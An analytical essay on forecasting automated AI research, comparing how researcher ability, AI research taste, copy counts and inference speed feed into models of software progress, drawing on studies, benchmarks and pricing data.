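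The medians of the fastest and slowest quarters are the 87.5th and 12.5th percentiles, which are 2.3 standard deviations apart. Ratios of 2 and 3 therefore imply a σ of 0.30 and 0.48, and put the best programmer in 1,000 at 2.5 to 4.4 times the median. The AI Futures Model's 3.7 falls within this range, although the experiments measured speed on set tasks rather than taste. The same person's work times also vary from day to day, so lasting differences between people are probably smaller than these ratios suggest.

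### When a star dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) tracks the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early. Each death removed one person from a field and left the rest in place. The coauthors' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. For a star with 50 active coauthors, that loss equals the work of 2.5 to 4 of them. A count of the star's own papers leaves out this contribution.

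In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined 452 such deaths and found an effect in the other direction. Collaborators published less in the star's field afterwards, but outsiders published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Part of a star's apparent contribution must therefore have come from keeping other people's ideas out. Life scientists compete for grants and journal space in ways that colleagues at an AI lab may not, so the size of these effects may not carry over.

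### What pay can and cannot show

AI researchers' pay looks like evidence of very large differences in ability. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough annual figures of $50,000 for a postdoc, $1 million for most researchers at frontier labs, and over $30 million for superstars. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered top OpenAI researchers packages of $100 million. If the 30-fold pay gap between most frontier-lab researchers and superstars matched the gap in ability between the median and the 99.9th percentile, σ would be 1.1, and each standard deviation would triple a researcher's ability.

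Epoch AI argues that a small edge in ability could produce the same gap in pay through what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. This effect occurs when the market is large and quantity can't easily replace quality. Usain Bolt won the 100 meters at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds and got most of the attention. An AI researcher's idea can reach nearly a billion ChatGPT users, so a slightly better idea can justify a very large salary. Labs may also be paying for trade secrets, skill at managing teams, or an advantage in a race they think only one company can win.

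If top researchers are 3.7 times as good as the median, a 30-fold pay gap means pay rises with the 2.6th power of ability. Shockley found the opposite pattern in 1957, when a researcher had to produce 30 to 50% more to earn a 10% raise. Pay exaggerated differences in ability in one market and understated them in the other, so the ratio of top to median ability can't be inferred from pay. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite salary differences as one reason to think ability varies widely, and Epoch AI's argument weakens that part of their case.

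Pay is more informative about whether numbers can replace ability. A lab that could get the same results from 30 researchers at a million dollars each would have little reason to pay one person more than $30 million. Unless secrets and rivalry explain the offers, labs seem to believe that some people can do work that no team of ordinary researchers could. That counts against converting a top researcher into an equivalent number of median ones.

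### Testing taste directly

Jaffe and Sherburn measured research taste rather than relying on opinion. They gave 24 experts, recently at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, eight AI research problems, with at least two people on each. The experts designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote all the code. Each expert had 40 hours on one H100 chip. The test measures taste by the compute needed to reach a given score, so someone who needs half as much compute has twice the taste.

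The human results varied widely. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

The best AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the expert baseline, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The baseline was the best human attempt on each problem, and problems had three human attempts on average. If taste varies among experts as much as it does in the AI Futures Model, the best of three experts is typically about 1.4 times the median expert. Opus 5.5 would then be at 3.3 times the median (range 1.6 to more than 6), close to the 99.9th percentile. This placement is rough, because the best of three attempts also depends partly on luck.

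Measured by final score instead of compute, the same model's lead over the experts was a factor of only 1.14. The test also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the compute measure for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. None of the submissions they classified, human or AI, contained a truly new component, so the test provides little evidence about the rare ideas that make some researchers famous.

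Models do worse at judging proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another only an estimated 77% of the time, even though they had discussed their disagreements and the benchmark kept only judgments they felt strongly about. If experts disagree this often about which proposal is better, their estimates of how much better a colleague's taste is should have wide error bars.

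### Beyond the best human

Some forecasts extend the scale beyond the best human. AI Futures Project defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best human's lead over the median researcher, measured in standard deviations. That puts it 9.3 standard deviations above the median, where the lognormal formula gives 3.7³, or about 51, times the median researcher's taste. On a bell curve, roughly one person in 10^20 would reach that level, so we can't check this value against human data.

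Kokotajlo and Lifland think experiment selection alone leaves room for at least a factor of 1,000 above the human range. They see no sign that ability levels off among the best people, and no reason to expect the best human so far to be near the limit. They speculate that with a thousand or a million Earths, someone would have about 10 times the taste of today's best researchers. Under the lognormal distribution, if the population were a million times larger, the best researcher would be one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, but would have only 3.4 times the taste. Reaching 10 times requires a distribution with a fatter tail, and surveys of a dozen people are too small to distinguish the two.

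Greater ability may bring larger gains above the human range than within it, because the first researcher to surpass everyone else could find ideas that are easy for it and that all earlier researchers missed, while the second-best human has to compete with the best. But such a researcher would still have to test its ideas on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the returns to intelligence are poorly understood, and propose measuring how research effort responds to small increases in AI capability instead of assuming a formula. This avoids extrapolating from the human range, but the measurements have to be updated as the systems improve.

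### A thousand copies of one top researcher

Even if a forecaster knew exactly how good the best researcher is, a thousand copies of that researcher would count as only 63 under the parallelization exponent of 0.6, and perhaps fewer, because identical copies tend to have similar ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this lack of variety multiplies the pace of research by between 0.28 and 0.95. At the low end, it more than cancels their 2.5-fold gain from making everyone as good as the best researcher.

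Epoch AI gives an example in which a lab has enough chips to run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Adding more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to get the same two insights. By the same reasoning, a thousand superstars would still have only ten experiments. Even if every experiment produced an insight, the lab would get 3.3 times as many as from one superstar.

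The copies would be most useful on decisions the original never had time to make. A human star can plan a few projects closely and has to leave the rest to colleagues, while a lab with a thousand copies could apply the same judgment to every experiment. This is the gain of 1.9 to 3.4 from raising the whole staff to the level of the best. A lab can get this gain only once, and any further copies add labor only as extra staff would.

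## Deciding whether ability multiplies labor or the value of experiments

Suppose every copy in the example lab is 3.7 times as good as a median researcher, the AI Futures Model's ratio for the best researcher in 1,000. The effect on software progress depends on what a forecaster multiplies by 3.7. With copies of average ability, progress was 15 times as fast as before. With the better copies, it is 22 times as fast as before if ability multiplies the number of copies, 29 times if it multiplies their labor, and 56 times if it multiplies the value of every experiment.

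| What the 3.7 multiplies | Effect on the pace | Pace of progress | Same effect in ordinary copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 3.7^0.3 = 1.5 | 22 | 3.7 |
| Labor | 3.7^0.5 = 1.9 | 29 | 8.9 |
| Value of each experiment | 3.7 | 56 | 78 |

The last column shows how many ordinary copies would have to replace each copy to reach the same pace. The range is narrower if the lab's best people already steer much of the work. With a gain of 1.9 instead of 3.7, the column would read 18, 21 and 29.

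Another approach treats ability as determining which research tasks AI can do. This approach matters most while people still do part of the research, so it has no row in a table about a fully automated lab.

### Better researchers as extra copies

Davidson and Houlden express improvements in AI as equivalent numbers of extra copies, so that a single growth equation can cover AI that is cheaper, faster or smarter. Taken literally, a researcher 3.7 times as good counts as 3.7 researchers. The discount for parallel work and the limit from experiment compute then both apply, so the pace of research rises by a factor of only 3.7^0.3, or about 1.5.

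Perhaps no number of average people could do in a month what one genius can. Someone who had read and understood the whole internet could make connections that a team of ordinary specialists would miss, however they divided up the reading. Tadepalli makes the same point by comparing first-year students with Alec Radford.

Davidson accepts this, but replies that he converts only marginal gains in ability into extra copies. Suppose that raising researchers' ability by one standard deviation speeds up research 1.5-fold, and that tripling their number does the same. He then counts one standard deviation as equivalent to tripling the number of copies. He assumes that each further standard deviation brings the same 1.5-fold speed-up, so someone 5.7 standard deviations above the average would speed up research tenfold. He would count this as equivalent to about 500 times as many copies, even though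 that many average researchers might never achieve the same speed-up. Davidson's method assumes that copies can substitute for ability and that extra copies keep helping without limit. He calls both assumptions unrealistic but hopes they will roughly cancel out.

The reply is consistent as an accounting method, but it doesn't lead to 22. On Davidson's illustrative numbers, the best researcher in 1,000, who is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, would speed up research 3.5-fold. The example lab would then reach 53, close to the figure for more valuable experiments. The 22 comes from treating "3.7 times as good" as 3.7 times as many researchers, which is hard to justify because a better researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work.

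The result therefore depends on how much a small gain in ability speeds up research, and Davidson's estimates of this differ. His model implied that ten times the effective training compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) makes researchers progress four times as fast. When he checked this against survey data, he got 2.2 times as fast, and concluded that he may have given ability too much weight.

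*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also objects to the unit, calling parallel workers "a much less natural unit than research taste quality".

### Better researchers as more labor

A better researcher may get more done in a day, like a faster one. In that case, as with speed, experiment compute is the only limit that applies, and the pace rises by a factor of 3.7^0.5. This treatment suits abilities such as writing correct code the first time or finding bugs quickly.

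Cunningham and colleagues take roughly this approach. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, more capable AI helps in that model only by getting more research work out of each unit of inference compute. Leaving out research taste could make a large difference. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort rises by roughly 9% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that taste, if it kept improving at the rate in their test, would add roughly 15% per point to effective experiment compute. If AI directed all the experiments and they took 60% of research spending, taste would add about another 9% per point to research effort, doubling the total if the two effects don't overlap.

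Skill at choosing experiments is the hardest ability to treat as a multiplier on labor. Suppose two researchers have the same chips for a week. One settles a question with a single experiment, while the other runs five experiments without settling it. More colleagues wouldn't help the second researcher, because the chips are already in use. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) notes that failed ideas use up computing power as well as human labor, so a researcher who avoids them saves both.

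METR's simpler forecasting model nevertheless omits research taste. Kwa, who built it, thinks of early taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires, and he ignores taste at later stages. This keeps the model to eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. But Kwa acknowledges that progress could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development far more efficient.

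Jaffe and Sherburn found some evidence that taste and coding can be separated. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 times the expert baseline when it directed a separate coding agent and 0.80 times when it wrote the code itself, a difference well within the margin of error. The coding agent was also Opus 4.8, so the comparison shows only that the model's judgment didn't depend on doing its own coding.

### Better researchers as more valuable experiments

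The AI Futures Model gives labor and taste different jobs. Coding labor and computing power determine how many experiments the lab gets done, and taste determines how much each one is worth. In the notation used here:

g = T × X × S^(−β)

X = [q × (C^0.65)^r + (1−q) × (L^0.5)^r]^(1/r)

T is the lab's average research taste, X is its experiment throughput, and g, S and β have the same meanings as before. L is now coding labor alone. The calculation has four steps:

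1. The model splits coding into many tasks. The share that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as AI gets more capable. Human and AI work on these tasks add up to L, on the assumption that plenty of one kind of coding makes up poorly for a shortage of another.
2. An exponent of about 0.5 discounts coding labor for parallel work, and one of 0.65 allows for diminishing returns to experiment compute.
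3. A CES formula combines the two into X. The weight on compute is q, and r is about −0.155, which makes labor and compute slightly harder to substitute for each other than in Cobb-Douglas.
4. Taste multiplies the result.

Because T multiplies X and is not an input to it, doubling taste doubles the pace even when chips are scarce. The developers argue that automated coding gets experiments running sooner, while taste helps the lab choose better research directions and experiments and learn more from them. They expect further gains in coding to matter less as compute for experiments runs short.

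In this model, better taste can make progress accelerate without any extra labor or chips. If each doubling of the software level S brings m doublings of taste and X is fixed, the pace is proportional to S^(m−β), so progress accelerates whenever m exceeds β. The developers call this a taste-only singularity. With α = 0.5, m would have to exceed 2β if taste multiplied labor instead, and 3.3β if it counted as extra copies.

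Forecasters could apply this treatment to the wrong kind of ability. Using a measured 3.7-fold gap in coding speed as T, for example, would wrongly exempt faster coding from the compute limit. Taste may also depend on experiments more than the formula implies, because researchers acquire it by seeing results, and it could go out of date when methods change.

The formula also assumes that a better researcher saves labor and compute in the same proportion. Suppose instead that each finding takes 3.7 times less compute but just as much labor, because the researcher spends longer planning each run. The 3.7 then multiplies only C in the simple production function, and the pace rises by a factor of 3.7^(1−α). With α = 0.5 this gives 29, the same as multiplying labor, but only because labor and compute have equal exponents at that value. At α = 0.3, multiplying labor by 3.7 would raise the pace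 1.5-fold, and multiplying compute by 3.7 would raise it 2.5-fold.

Jaffe and Sherburn treat taste as extra experiment compute when they add it to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but as a multiplier on all research effort in the AI Futures Model. Before putting their number into a model, a forecaster should check which way that model treats taste.

### Why scarce compute widens the gap

Extra labor produces ideas and code that still need chips to test them. If experiment compute doesn't grow, each addition to labor contributes less because it has less compute to work with. Choosing better experiments gets more out of the chips the lab already has.

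In the simple production function, the value treatment gives a result 3.7^(1−α) times that of the labor treatment. This factor is 1.9 when α is 0.5 and 2.7 when α is 0.25. The Chinese companies' accounts suggested an α close to 0.25. If labor were the only thing in short supply, α would be 1 and the two treatments would give the same result.

The gap also grows if labor and compute are harder to substitute for each other than in a Cobb-Douglas model. In Forethought's example of this, the pace is capped at 32 times today's.

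| | Cobb-Douglas | Formula with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Average ability | 15 | 7.5 |
| Extra copies | 22 | 9 |
| More labor | 29 | 10 |
| More valuable experiments | 56 | 28 |

If the pace of research has a ceiling, making every copy 3.7 times as good raises the pace by only a third when ability counts as labor. If ability instead multiplies the value of experiments, the pace still rises 3.7-fold, and the ceiling rises from 32 to 118. The more copies the lab already has, the closer it is to the ceiling and the less additional labor raises the pace.

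A lab might avoid part of this problem by moving into research that needs less computing power. One developer of the AI Futures Model expects labs to do this once labor is abundant, and he adjusts his personal forecast toward faster progress because the model leaves this shift out. The shift would raise α and bring the treatments closer together.

### Ability as the share of tasks AI can do

Tadepalli's model suits the period before full automation. AI can do a share f of research tasks, and people can do all of them. Human and AI labor simply add together within a task that both can do. Across tasks, plenty of one makes up only partly for a shortage of another. The lab assigns everyone to where they add most, so people concentrate on the tasks AI can't do. Research capacity is then:

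R = [f^(1/ε) × A^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−f)^(1/ε) × H^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

A is AI labor, H is human labor, and ε is the substitution parameter between tasks, with a central value of 0.61. The formula holds as long as f is below A / (A + H). Above that point AI is spread too thin, people go back to helping with tasks it could do, and capacity is just A + H. This table gives capacity as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone:

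| AI labor relative to human labor | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 28 |
| 900 | 5.8 | 200 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 |

When AI can do half the tasks, increasing AI labor from 30 times human labor to an unlimited amount raises capacity by less than a fifth. When AI labor only equals human labor, raising the share of tasks AI can do from half to 90% adds nothing, because capacity can't exceed the total labor available. More capability and more output per unit of compute therefore can't replace each other. Tadepalli proves that in the long run capacity grows at the slower of two rates. One is the growth rate of AI labor, and the other is the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, divided by 1−ε.

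The numbers depend heavily on ε, which Tadepalli puts between 0 and 0.83. With half the tasks automated and unlimited AI labor, capacity is 2 times the human level if ε is 0 and 59 times if it is 0.83. METR's simpler model sets ε to 0, so effective labor is L / (1−f), where L is human labor. Automating 90% of the work then multiplies labor by 10 instead of 367.

Nobody can observe f directly either. Tadepalli infers its growth from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. He assumes that AI can do every task up to some length and none beyond it, and that the share of work in longer tasks falls off as a power law. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human work. A lab that had automated 50% of its work would reach 80% after one doubling and 92% after two. The sharp cutoff is a strong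 assumption, since some short tasks may need judgment that AI lacks. A direct count would be better. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has rated how far AI has automated each of 378 categories of its model research, but has published only the totals.

In this model, doing an automated task better counts as efficiency, just as doing it more cheaply does. If a lab had 900 times as much AI labor as human labor but AI could do only half the tasks, making AI 3.7 times as good at those tasks would raise capacity from 5.8 to 5.9. The example lab is fully automated, so f is 1 and the 3.7 multiplies AI labor. Tadepalli applies the parallelization exponent to all research labor, so the gain in ability has the same effect as extra copies, and the example's values give 22.

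Tadepalli acknowledges that, within each task, the model still lets enough weak researchers add up to a strong one, though he finds this easier to accept there. He also acknowledges that it leaves out experiment compute and superhuman research taste. The model explains why a lab with partly capable AI can't catch up by running more of it, but it is poorly suited to predicting what happens when AI becomes better than the best people.

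### Do better researchers need less compute?

If ability only adds labor, a better researcher finishes sooner but needs the same experiments to reach a given finding. If ability also makes experiments more valuable, the better researcher needs fewer of them. Jaffe and Sherburn's test can distinguish these cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, which means it needed about 43% as much computing power as the best expert attempts. This is good evidence against treating all ability as labor.

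It doesn't establish the full multiplier, though. Each attempt used one chip and ran one experiment at a time, so twice the taste means reaching a score in half the time on the same hardware. This differs from needing half the hardware, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while extra chips only allow more experiments in each round. Labs run thousands of chips in parallel, and nobody has measured the multiplier at that scale.

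The benefit also depends on what the lab does with the compute it saves. A lab that can move on once it has a good enough result benefits from the faster finish, but a lab stuck on one hard problem may get only Opus 5.5's 1.14-fold lead in final score.

Some of the saving in compute comes from extra thinking. Claude Opus 5.0 used compute more efficiently as it used more tokens. In one version of the test, Jaffe and Sherburn made the model keep thinking while experiments ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the run had finished. The model began predicting results and listing conditions for stopping a run early. It became 1.38 times as efficient with compute, at 53% higher total cost, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain. To the extent that the saving in compute comes from extra labor, the example lab's figure should be closer to 29 than to 56.

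Prediction is one way thinking can replace compute, because a researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their test. The best models' error is about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation would allow. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that fine-tuning could let small models beat frontier models at predicting which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark.

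### Can more copies make up for weaker judgment?

If more copies could substitute for ability, a large enough group of weak researchers should find what a strong one finds. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by having AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature that ended in 2025. The study scored how closely the proposals matched papers that human researchers published in the first eight months of 2026, on parts such as the problem, the approach and the research plan. It used how closely the human papers matched one another as the baseline.

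The agents reached 18% of that standard on average, and groups up to 17 times larger leveled off well below it. The agents often picked the same problems as people, but seldom the same concrete approaches. Some of the models were lightweight, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so stronger models might do better, but the leveling off is still hard to reconcile with treating ability as equivalent to a larger number of researchers.

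*Does AI speed up research?* compares AI agents to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only the low branches. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements to frontier algorithms worth about a week of a professional's labor, but running an agent twice didn't produce two weeks' worth. Tadepalli's model would predict this, and he treats the robot's reach as equivalent to the share of tasks in his model.

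### How good AI research taste is now

Taste within a given problem is improving quickly. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03 on Jaffe and Sherburn's compute measure, and Opus 5.5 scored 2.3. The best models' score on this measure doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Taste will therefore grow almost five times as fast in a forecast that uses the compute measure for T as in one that uses final scores.

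AI agents look much weaker at choosing what to work on. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six frontier models propose small experiments based on seven language-processing papers, rank them and forecast whether each would succeed. A separate agent attempted all 415 experiments. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. The agents' top choices matched the auditors' favorites more often than random picks did, but they weren't shown to be better than the experiment the agent had written first. That comparison could understate the agents' taste, because an agent may write its best idea first. Teams of agents cost more without clearly producing better proposals.

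Tests that compare AI with human choices have a different weakness, because a model with better taste than the researchers would lose points for disagreeing with them. Anthropic still uses human choices as the standard in its TASTE benchmark because the value of a research proposal is so hard to verify. Zhong and colleagues checked whether the unusual AI proposals in their study were good ideas that people had overlooked. In a blinded review, experts rated AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success, and the proposals that matched no human paper did worst.

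For AI like today's, a multiplier on the value of experiments is easiest to defend when someone else has chosen the problem and results come back quickly. Applying it to the choice of research directions would assume an ability that AI hasn't shown in these tests.

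## Dividing inference compute among copies, speed and larger models

More copies, faster copies and more able copies all draw on the same inference compute. The example so far has assumed that the lab can run 30 copies per researcher at 30 times human speed with the compute it would use for 900 copies at human speed. But a chip generates fewer tokens in total when it runs a few fast copies than when it runs many slow ones, and the difference is large enough to change the estimate.

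### How a chip trades output for speed

Chips handle requests in batches, because one reading of the model's parameters from memory serves every request in the batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts with the simplest case, a model on one chip working with short texts:

time per token = the larger of (size of model in memory / memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × batch size / arithmetic speed)

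chip time used per token = time per token / batch size

In a small batch, reading the model's parameters from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, so adding another copy's request reduces the GPU time per token without slowing the other copies. On an H100 with 16-bit parameters, the reading and the arithmetic take equally long at a batch size of about 300. Beyond that size, adding requests slows every copy and no longer reduces the GPU time per token.

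Shrinking the batch below 300 doesn't speed up a single chip, because it still has to read the whole model. For more speed, a lab has to split the model over several chips, each of which reads only its own part. The chips have to combine their results about four times per layer, which takes longer with more chips. Bigger batches also mean more data to exchange, so fast copies need smaller batches as well as more chips.

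As a model nears its top speed, further gains in speed take far more computing power per copy. Erdil estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, runs efficiently on H100s at 61 tokens a second, with 58 requests sharing eight chips. Its top speed is 122 tokens a second, with a single request on 48 chips, so doubling the speed takes about 350 times as much computing power per copy.

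A larger model costs more per token and runs more slowly. In the same calculations, Llama 3 70B costs $0.27 per million tokens at 107 tokens a second, while the larger model, with about six times as many parameters, costs $1.31 at 61 tokens a second. A simpler version of Erdil's model predicts that top speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. Google's PaLM models roughly fit this prediction, taking 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

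Better methods can make fast inference cheaper. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a similar cost per token. Better chips helped less in Erdil's comparison, where each new Nvidia generation up to the H100 raised speed at a given cost by about 25%.

### When speed is worth its price

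Suppose a copy at s times normal speed uses s^κ times as much compute per hour as a normal copy. If fast tokens cost the same as slow ones, κ is 1, because a copy that is twice as fast simply uses twice as many tokens. If fast tokens cost more, κ is above 1. On a fixed budget, the number of copies is then proportional to s^(−κ). The parallelization exponent λ applies to copies but not to speed, so:

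effective labor ∝ (s^(−κ))^λ × s = s^(1−κλ)

Extra speed is worth the compute it uses as long as κλ is below 1. Greenblatt and Lifland's automated company uses a fifth of a chip for each unit of speed, which amounts to κ = 1. Because λ is below 1, a lab should always prefer faster copies to more copies at that rate.

AI companies now sell faster service from the same model, so anyone can estimate κ from public prices. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price per token. An hour of a fast copy therefore costs 2.5 × 2 = 5 times as much as an hour of a standard one. This gives κ = ln 5 / ln 2.5 = 1.76, so speed is worth buying if λ is below 0.57.

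With the example lab's λ of 0.6, five standard copies supply 5^0.6, or 2.63, times the labor of one. A fast copy uses the same compute as those five and supplies 2.5 times the labor of one standard copy, which is 5% less than the five supply. With a λ of 0.3, which Greenblatt and Lifland's numbers imply for very large workforces, the five copies supply only 1.62 times the labor of one, so the fast copy supplies 54% more than they do.

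Other prices favor copies more strongly. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, reported that Anthropic's fast mode launched in February 2026 at six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold speed. OpenAI's *Speed* describes a setting in the coding agent Codex that makes GPT-5.5 run 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the credits. The software company WorkOS tested OpenAI's priority service on one task, with four runs at each setting. The task finished 1.47 times as fast at about 1.9 times the cost.

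| Offer | Speed | Price per token | Cost per copy-hour | κ | Speed pays if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.5 | 6 | 15 | 2.96 | 0.34 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 1.76 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 in Codex | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.26 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI priority service, measured by WorkOS | 1.47 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.67 | 0.37 |

The measured figure is a reason to be cautious about the advertised ones. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the speed-up applies to writing tokens, not to the wait before the first one. An agent also spends time running tests and other tools, which fast mode doesn't shorten, so the agent's work speeds up by less than 2.5 times.

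List prices are also an uncertain guide to a lab's own costs. A markup that is the same for both speeds cancels out of κ, but the premium for speed can change for commercial reasons. Anthropic charged $150 per million output tokens for fast mode on Opus 4.7 and $50 on Opus 4.8, a much bigger drop than new chips would explain. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $60 when the standard price was $30. According to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a promotion then cut the standard price to $20. If the fast price stayed at $60, the break-even λ fell from 0.57 to 0.45 without any hardware change.

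The rule also implies that a lab should pay at most s^((1−λ)/λ) times the standard price per token for a copy that is s times as fast. For a 2.5-fold speed-up, that is 1.8 times the price at λ = 0.6 and 8.5 times at λ = 0.3. When Erdil fitted his model to the speeds and prices that companies offered, he found that customers seemed to value a token in proportion to roughly the cube of its speed. A research lab would have the same preference if its λ were 0.25. This is weak evidence about research, because many of those customers were people waiting for a response at a screen. Anthropic drew a similar distinction when it launched fast mode, recommending it for live debugging and the standard mode for long autonomous runs, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported.

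In practice κ rises with speed, from near 1 when batches are very large to arbitrarily high values as a model approaches its top speed. If κ were constant, the best choice would be either one extremely fast copy or a huge number of very slow ones. Because κ rises, a lab should increase speed until κ for the next small increase reaches 1/λ, which is 1.67 for the example lab. If λ falls as the workforce grows, a bigger lab should run its copies faster.

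### What 30 times human speed costs

Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, measured an output speed of 103 tokens a second. If a second of human thought equals 13 tokens, the model runs at about 8 times human speed at the standard price. The example lab's copies would need 390 tokens a second, or 3.8 times the standard speed. If κ is still 1.76 at that speed, each token would cost 2.7 times the standard price.

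The lab then needs about 490,000 H100s for its 30 copies per researcher, up from 180,000. If it has only 180,000, it can run 11 copies per researcher at 30 times human speed. This gives it 126 times the original labor, down from 231, and makes software progress 11 times as fast as before, down from 15. With the same chips, the lab could run 114 copies per researcher at the standard 8 times human speed. That would give it 136 times the original labor and make software progress 12 times as fast, so at λ = 0.6 the lab gains nothing from the extra speed.

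Specialized chips could change this. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports up to 750 tokens a second from GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware, which would be 58 times human speed. If a service is seven times as fast as the standard one, it is worth paying up to 3.7 times as much per token for it at λ = 0.6, and over 90 times as much at λ = 0.3.

### Larger models or more copies

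The lab can also spend its budget on a better model. In November 2026, Anthropic set the standard price of Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Anthropic charges the same for its smaller model, Opus 5.5, in fast mode. The lab can therefore buy either more ability or more speed at the same price per token.

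The cost per hour differs, because a fast copy uses more tokens in that time. For the price of one fast copy of Opus 5.5, a lab can run five standard copies, or 2.5 standard copies of Fable 5.2 if both models have the same standard speed. The table gives the labor from each choice, relative to one standard copy of Opus 5.5. It treats a copy of Fable as equal in ability to a copy of Opus, to show how much better Fable would have to be to match the other choices.

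| Same spending per hour | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five standard copies of Opus 5.5 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| One fast copy of Opus 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 standard copies of Fable 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

At λ = 0.6, Fable is the best choice if each copy supplies more than 1.5 times the labor of an Opus copy. In general, a model that costs m times as much to run must supply more than m^λ times the labor per copy to beat extra copies. The requirement is lower if greater ability makes every experiment more valuable. With α = 0.5, Fable would then need to make experiments only 1.23 times as valuable. At λ = 0.3, extra copies add so little labor that speed is the main alternative to ability, and Fable must supply 1.9 times the labor of an Opus copy.

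Forecasters need a more general exchange rate between ability and copies, since they can't look up the price of a future model. Cunningham and colleagues write the effective number of AI researchers as:

N = K × C^γ

K is inference compute and C is capability, defined as e raised to the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The value of γ comes from *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, a 2023 report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI on how far developers can reduce training compute by using more inference compute, or the reverse. The report implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. One more point on the index is then equivalent to 16% to 35% more inference compute, and ten more points are equivalent to 4.5 to 20 times as much inference compute.

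This is an early estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues don't put much weight on it. It is out of date, and it divides one study's result by another's, although the two studies used different tasks and different generations of models.

Davidson and Houlden estimate how many doublings of the number of copies would be as useful as one doubling of training efficiency. They got about 1.7 from toy machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. They gave more weight to the experiments and settled on 2, which makes doubling training efficiency as useful as having four times as many copies.

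Each figure has two parts. With twice the efficiency, the lab can train a model as good as one that would previously have taken twice the compute. The better model gets more done per unit of inference compute, which accounts for 1.2 of the 1.7 doublings, or 2.0 of the 2.5. The remaining 0.5 in each case comes from needing less compute to run the model. A lab that doubled its training compute would normally make the model about 1.4 times as large, and running it would take about 1.4 times as much compute. An efficiency gain brings the same improvement without the extra size.

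The two approaches give similar estimates, although they use different units. In the data Cunningham and colleagues use, doubling training compute raises the Epoch index by about 4.5 points. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, that gain is equivalent to between one and two doublings of inference compute, close to Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 to 2.0 before counting the saving on running costs. But the evidence comes from models from 2023 or earlier, toy experiments and differences among people, and none of it comes from AI systems doing AI research.

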